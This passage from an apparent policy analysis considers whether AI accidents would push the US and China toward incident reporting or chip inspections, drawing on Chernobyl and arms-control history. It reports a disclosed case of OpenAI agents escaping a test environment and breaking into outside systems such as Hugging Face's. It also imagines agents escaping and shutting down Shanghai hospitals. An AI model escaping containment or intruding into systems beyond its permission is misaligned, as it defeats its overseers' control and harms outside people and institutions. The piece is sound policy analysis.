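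The accidents so far have been too small to have this effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Singer expects Beijing to want an explanation if a Chinese company is the next victim. The disclosure may have helped persuade the two governments in September to plan a channel for reporting incidents, but both dismissed calls for a slowdown that same month.

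Larger accidents and crises in other fields have tended to produce reporting rules before inspections. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, but does not provide for reactor inspections. The Cuban Missile Crisis led within a year to a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where a ban would have been hardest to check. American and Soviet inspectors did not visit each other's missile sites until 1988. By contrast, the IAEA's inspectors got wider powers after they discovered that Iraq had been cheating.

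An accident could also make agreement harder. If American AI agents escaped and shut down hospitals in Shanghai, Chinese officials might not believe it was an accident, and the developer might not be able to prove it. The Chinese government could respond by cutting contacts, as it did after the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, or by building stronger models of its own for defence. An accident caused by a Chinese model in the United States could make the American government react in the same way. The fear caused by an accident is most likely to help agreement if both countries suffer, or if they agree on what went wrong. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face incident and answer questions, which would have been an easy way to practise explaining what went wrong.

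Even if an accident frightened both governments into wanting an agreement, they would still need workable terms. If engineers had not yet tested inspection equipment that protects secrets, the two countries would have to choose between shutting down data centres and giving each other's inspectors very wide access. Their fear might fade before they agreed on either. Testing such equipment together on a rack of chips now would not make China accept inspections, but when both governments were most willing to consider them, it could give them a way to inspect that reveals less.
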